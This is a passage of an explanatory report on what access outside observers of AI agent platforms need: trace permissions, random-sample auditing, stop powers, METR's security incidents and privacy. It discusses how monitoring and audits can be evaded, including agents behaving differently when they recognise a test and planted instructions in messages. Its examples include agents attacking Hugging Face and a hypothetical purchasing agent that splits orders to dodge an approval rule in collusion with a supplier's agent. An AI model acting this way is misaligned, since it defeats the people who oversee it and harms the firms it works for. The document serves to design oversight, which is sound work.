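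| The law, continuously | The Consolidated Audit Trail, the FCA's transaction reports | Every trading day | Orders and trades in fixed fields | The regulator |

Agreements have given outsiders the deepest access. OpenAI gave the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, which none of the laws in the table explicitly guarantees. But a company can refuse the next time, so a regulator can't build permanent supervision on this kind of access. Although Anthropic had worked with the UK AI Security Institute before, by September 2026 it had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

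Deep access doesn't guarantee freedom to publish either. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw chains of thought, but its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR had better terms at Anthropic in the autumn, when it assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

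Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains such terms by saying that the company can't make everything public, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who share what they can of it along with their conclusions. METR's assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The Digital Services Act has a better rule for audits, because the authorities receive the complete report and can judge both the evidence and the redactions.

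### A study of 63 public documents

Even an observer who can see every record may find that nobody has to act on her reports. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined how much public documents reveal about the controls on AI agents. They chose 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical guides and governance frameworks, that described systems able to act and gave some detail about how. One researcher recorded whether each document showed certain functions clearly, showed them partly, or left them unclear or absent.

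| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The researcher didn't automatically count a model's check of its own work as independent validation, and counted a feedback form as a clear route to challenge an action only if the document said how someone would review the complaint. The only document with a clear route was a general framework for designing AI that people can contest, and it didn't describe an agent in use.

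The counts don't show that real platforms lack these controls. A company may describe its complaints procedure in its terms of service or an internal manual, and research papers concentrate on what an agent can do. Shi and DiFranzo found the same pattern when they counted the 17 other documents separately, but that is a small number. They also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and no second person repeated the coding. Another coder might well have moved some documents between "clearly" and "partly", but probably not enough to close the gap between 37 and 1.

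They argue that a detailed trace can make a platform look accountable when it isn't. Suppose an agent cancels a driver's shift because of a mistake in its data. The platform may have logged every step, but the driver can't see the log, doesn't know which organisation is responsible and has nobody to ask for a correction. More logging would record more about her without helping her.

Shi and DiFranzo propose a single record for each consequential action, with its own identifier and a different view for each kind of reader. The record links the original request, the permission and policy in force, the tool call, the time, and any check or human decision. The views differ as follows:

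- The person or firm that uses the agent sees what it changed and what they can still undo.
- Developers see the full sequence of steps and errors.
- Auditors see permissions, the versions of the policy and software, and any occasion on which someone overrode a check.
- An affected person sees only the action that involved her, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and how to get it corrected.

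The shared identifier lets people compare their different views of the same action. For example, the firm might tell the driver that it cancelled her shift because she had arrived late, while the auditor's view shows that the agent had ranked drivers by age. The driver's complaint and the auditor's finding would then support each other. Without the identifier, people might not notice that both concerned the same event.

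The design is untested, and it requires every firm whose agents took part in an action to record the identifier, or at least to number each hand-off as brokers and exchanges do. The identifier must not work as a password, since the driver may need to show it to a union, a lawyer or an equality body.

### The table of permissions

The table below applies these ideas to four observer roles. Embedded evaluators count as auditors here, because they check a company's claims from outside. Researchers and equality bodies count as ethics monitors. An incident investigator is someone admitted to find out what happened after a serious failure.

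"Live status" means which agents are currently running, paused or failing. A cell marked C is based on a case in which such observers already have the permission, or work without it, though often in only one country or company. A cell marked P is a proposal.

| Role | Live status | Traces | Message content | Chain of thought | Identities | Test rights | Interviews | Power to stop an agent | Publication |
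|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | In an emergency (P) | Fixed fields daily; the rest on request (C) | For stated agents and dates (P) | In serious cases (P) | Codes; names on request (C) | Yes, also unannounced (C) | Any staff (C) | Can order a stop (C) | Decisions, without confidential evidence (C) |
| Auditor | No (P) | Own sample, plus queries (P) | For actions in the sample or flagged by a query (P) | If the question concerns motives or monitoring (C) | Codes (P) | On a copy (C) | Yes (C); own choice of staff, in private (P) | No (C) | Redacted report; full copy to the regulator (C) |
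| Ethics monitor | No (P) | Coded records for an approved project (C) | Summaries first, then text in a secure environment (C) | No (P) | Codes and relevant traits, such as sex (P) | Through a regulator (C) | Affected people; staff who agree (P) | No; can send an urgent warning (P) | Own results, without company approval (C) |
| Incident investigator | Agents involved, until contained (P) | All for the incident (C) and the weeks before (P) | All for the same period (P) | Unedited (C) | Owners of the agents involved (P) | The original models, in isolation (P) | Yes (C), including managers (P) | No; can require preservation of evidence (P) | No approval; can dispute redactions publicly (P) |

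The affected person has no row in the table because she isn't observing the platform. She still needs her own view of the record and a way to challenge it. Her complaint may also bring in one of the observers.

### Who should be able to stop an agent

Giving observers the power to stop an agent is appealing because an auditor who sees one sending a customer's savings to a fraudster shouldn't have to wait for her annual report to act. OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the attack still happened. Shi and DiFranzo likewise ask whether each checker can stop the action it is checking.

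An auditor who can stop agents becomes partly responsible for how the platform runs. At the end of the year she would have to judge the results of her own decisions, which separation of duties is meant to prevent. Firms would also have a reason to keep her away from sensitive agents. And if, at six in the morning, she mistakenly stopped an agent that assigns delivery shifts, dozens of drivers might lose a day's pay.

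This power would be better placed in a check within the platform that runs separately from the agent and pauses an action before it becomes irreversible. The operator installs the check, and the auditor tests whether it works. For a transfer to a new account, the check might compare the recipient with the customer's instructions and hold the payment if they differ. Shi and DiFranzo would make such checks stricter the harder an action is to repair, so a search would need none, while buying a non-refundable ticket would need a strong one.

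Auditors and ethics monitors also need a quick way to warn the operator. The operator could name a person on duty who must reply within, say, 15 minutes and record the decision, with an automatic copy to the regulator. Harm can continue until then, and a very fast agent can do a lot of it in 15 minutes. The check within the platform has to cover those cases, because no outside observer could react in time.

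Regulators, unlike the other observers, already have a legal responsibility to intervene. Authorities in the EU can order a company to withdraw an unlawful product, and the Commission can impose interim measures under the Digital Services Act. An order is slower than giving regulators a button to shut down the platform, but the company can challenge it in court, and someone who steals an official's password can't shut down the platform.

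Incident investigators need control over evidence more than over agents. An investigator should be able to require the operator to copy an agent's memory, logs and files before changing anything, so that a repair doesn't erase evidence, as one did at OpenAI. If people are still being harmed, the operator should stop the agent first, even if doing so destroys some evidence.

### Other disputed permissions

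**Chain of thought** helped the Hugging Face investigators establish why the agents had attacked, but it may contain trade secrets and private details. An auditor needs it to check whether a company would notice an agent hiding its intentions, but not to check whether payments stayed within a limit.

The table denies ethics monitors access to an agent's reasoning, which is debatable. In many discrimination cases the outcome matters more than the intention, so a monitor can compare how the agent treated women and men without reading its reasoning. She might miss an agent that deliberately avoided hiring older people but did so too rarely to affect the statistics. If she suspected this, she could take the case to a regulator.

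Observers usually don't need **identities** at first. US securities regulators use codes for most of their work and ask brokers for names when they need them. An ethics monitor may need to know a person's sex or age but rarely their name. Incident investigators are the exception, because they have to ask each owner for instructions and logs that the platform doesn't hold.

**Live status** is of limited use to observers. Stock market investigators reconstruct events from records that arrive the next morning. A live view would mainly help someone who could intervene, and it would be especially useful to a thief because it would show what each firm was buying at that moment.

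**Interviews** are less useful if the company chooses which staff take part, as OpenAI does for Apollo. The company could instead give auditors a list of jobs without names, such as those that allow someone to switch off a monitor, and let them choose whom to interview from the people who hold those jobs. It would lose some control over what staff disclose, so it would need to tell them in writing which subjects are confidential.

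**Publication** permissions follow the most favourable terms in the cases. The auditor's terms come from the Digital Services Act, and the ethics monitor's come from the same law's rules for researchers. Incident investigators have had no comparable right, since OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the August report on the Hugging Face attack. The proposal would give investigators the terms METR has at Anthropic. They should also be able to send the full report to a regulator, because METR's November assessment shows how much a company can redact even when it can't veto the conclusions.

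### What a random sample can find

Suppose 12 firms share a platform, ten that deliver parcels and two that sell them supplies. Their 400 agents buy tyres and fuel, hire vans and offer shifts to self-employed drivers, taking a total of 480,000 actions a day. If one action in 1,000 breaks a rule, there are 480 breaches a day.

An auditor can't read 480,000 actions, so she draws 3,000 at random from the complete list. Each has a 0.1% chance of being a breach, so the chance that all 3,000 are clean is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. She therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, and on average she would find three. At two minutes per action, the work would take 100 hours.

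If she finds none, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, but there could still be more than 400 breaches a day. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every breach she reads. If half of them look innocent, her chance of noticing at least one falls to about 78%.

The sample gives much weaker evidence about each firm. If every firm's agents make 40,000 actions a day, the sample includes about 250 from each. If a firm broke a rule in one action in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that the sample included none of its breaches. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach at each such firm, the auditor would need nearly 3,000 actions from each, or about 35,000 in total, and more than 1,100 hours to read them.

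Some misconduct wouldn't show up even then. One delivery firm requires a person to approve any purchase over €5,000. Its buying agent needs €18,000 worth of tyres, so it messages three of the firm's other agents. Each of the four orders €4,500 worth, and the supplier's agent agrees to deliver them together. Nobody at the firm sees that the price is well above what the supplier usually charges.

The scheme consists of eight actions: three messages, four orders and the supplier's agreement. Each has a 1 in 160 chance of being in the sample of 3,000. The chance that the sample includes at least two of the eight is about 0.1%, and the auditor would need more than two to understand what had happened. If she saw only one €4,500 order, she would probably mark it as correct because it is below the limit.

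### What each observer would ask next

**The auditor** would query all the records rather than read more of them. She could search for every group of same-day orders from one firm to one supplier in which each order was below the approval limit but the total was above it. If the query returned 14 groups, she would open the traces and messages for only those groups and report whether the approval rule works. Some groups will have a legitimate explanation, such as four depots that each ran out of fuel.

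The query works because she already suspects that agents split orders. A random sample can reveal kinds of misconduct she hadn't thought of, so she needs both. The platform also has to record the firm, the supplier, the amount and the time in the same format for every order, or she will miss some groups.

**The regulator** would compare firms. If 11 of the 14 groups, at six firms, involved the same supplier's agent, the regulator would have reason to request the supplier's name and the agent's messages to its customers. None of the six firms could have seen this pattern in its own records. If the messages showed that the agent had suggested splitting the orders to hide its prices, the regulator could order the supplier to suspend the agent, provided its legal powers covered that conduct.

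**The ethics monitor** would look at different actions, and might ask how many shifts the agents offer to women and to men. If women make up 30% of the available drivers but receive 22% of the shifts, she would request coded records to compare drivers with similar hours and locations. Neither the auditor's sample nor her query about orders would reveal this gap, because no single shift offer would look unlawful.

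**The incident investigator** would get involved if the harm were serious, for instance if the supplier took €600,000 and delivered nothing. He would ask for the complete transcripts of the agents involved, including their chains of thought, to find out whether the buying agent knew it was avoiding the approval rule. He could then restart a copy of that agent 100 times with the supplier's message and 100 times without it. If the copy split the order in 62 runs with the message and three without, the message would explain most of the behaviour, but the agent would also have split the order a few times unprompted.

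### When someone steals an observer's credentials

An observer with access to 12 firms' records is a more attractive target than any one of the firms. METR's evaluators hold confidential material from several AI companies, and METR's (2026) account of its two security incidents shows how ordinary mistakes can expose an observer.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents from a personal cloud server through an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently switched off its login, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key it used to reach public AI models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't notice because its evaluations routinely use a lot of computing, and the model's developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill or spending limit.

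In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. At about the same time, a fault in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished results accessible to anyone who knew how to exploit it. The viewer's database was supposed to contain only material about public models, but someone had accidentally included sensitive data. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

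METR sorts company data into four categories, from published results to highly sensitive information such as training methods and internal incidents. Hidden chains of thought fall into the second most sensitive category, along with the outputs of private models. Least privilege limited the damage in March, because the researcher whose server was compromised had no access to the two most sensitive categories and the attacker couldn't use that server to reach them. The May fault shows a weakness of least privilege, since restrictions on a category don't protect data that someone has misfiled in another.

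METR's general confidentiality policy has six levels. As METR explained in February, only researchers who work on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, and they refer to the model by a codename even among themselves. Staff log in with strong authentication, and most services accept only approved devices. Restricting who sees the outputs reduces the quality of the work, because a colleague who had seen the same suspicious behaviour at another company might never learn that it had happened again.

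The delivery platform could limit how much each observer can open. With a limit of 5,000 actions a day, the auditor could still read her sample of 3,000, but a thief who used her account for one day could copy only about 1% of that day's actions. Queries over the whole platform would return only counts and short lists. The limit would hinder an incident investigator, who needs complete transcripts, so he should work on machines at the operator's premises or in another secure environment. The operator should also set an alert for unusual use, because METR's experience shows that heavy use can look normal.

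An auditor who uses an AI agent to read the messages also has to protect that agent, because a message may contain instructions meant for it.

### Private information in the records

Suppose a driver tells the shift agent that she can't work on Thursdays because she is having chemotherapy. The message belongs in the trace, since it explains why the agent stopped offering her Thursday shifts. But every observer with permission to read the platform's messages could also read this one. Only nine of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance, so many proposals for better traces may overlook this problem.

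With separate views, the auditor who checks purchases wouldn't receive messages about shifts. The ethics monitor would begin with coded records of offers and working hours. She would open messages only for drivers whose treatment looked unusual, and only in a secure environment. The platform would log each message she opened.

Observers who see only the coded records may miss some harm, for example if the agent pressed the driver to explain her illness but kept offering her the usual number of shifts. The monitor would therefore still have to read a small random sample of messages, with the names removed.

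A similar conflict arises over how long the platform keeps its records. The driver may need months to realise that she is getting fewer shifts, but a permanent archive of her messages would be a form of surveillance. Shi and DiFranzo suggest different periods for different kinds of action, with longer storage for selected records once a dispute begins. The platform might keep shift decisions for two years and routine price searches for a month. Someone has to set these periods in advance, though, so the platform will sometimes delete a record that later matters.

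### Agents that recognise a test

An observer could avoid much of this private information by testing agents with invented customers, but a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. An agent might follow the approval rule when an order looks artificial and keep splitting real ones.

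Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out that evaluations of scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing goals it isn't supposed to have) produce behaviour that may not occur in real settings. They call for evidence from actual use and look for it in public sources. But those sources include only behaviour that someone has noticed and reported, so a hidden agreement between two purchasing agents would probably appear only in the platform's own records.

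Both problems are reasons to give observers access to records of real use, even when they also have the right to run tests. METR's staff at Anthropic can't read customers' data, so they have to judge customers' agents mainly from tests and whatever Anthropic reports.

An observer with access to both real and test purchases can compare how the agents handle each. Suppose the delivery firms' agents split 40 of 10,000 real purchases that needed approval, or 0.4%, and none of 500 test purchases. The agents could have recognised the tests, but the difference could also be chance. At the real rate, 500 tests would produce only two split orders on average, and there would be a 13% chance of seeing none. The observer would need about 750 tests without a split order to bring that chance down to 5%. Even then, the agents might be responding to some other difference between the tests and real purchases,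 such as price or supplier.

Real records show only situations that have already occurred, so an observer who wants to know what an agent would do if a supplier offered it a bribe may have to create the offer. She can make the test more convincing by copying a real purchase and changing one detail. This requires access to real purchases, which brings back the privacy risks that invented customers were supposed to avoid, so she should use orders for tyres rather than messages about drivers' health.
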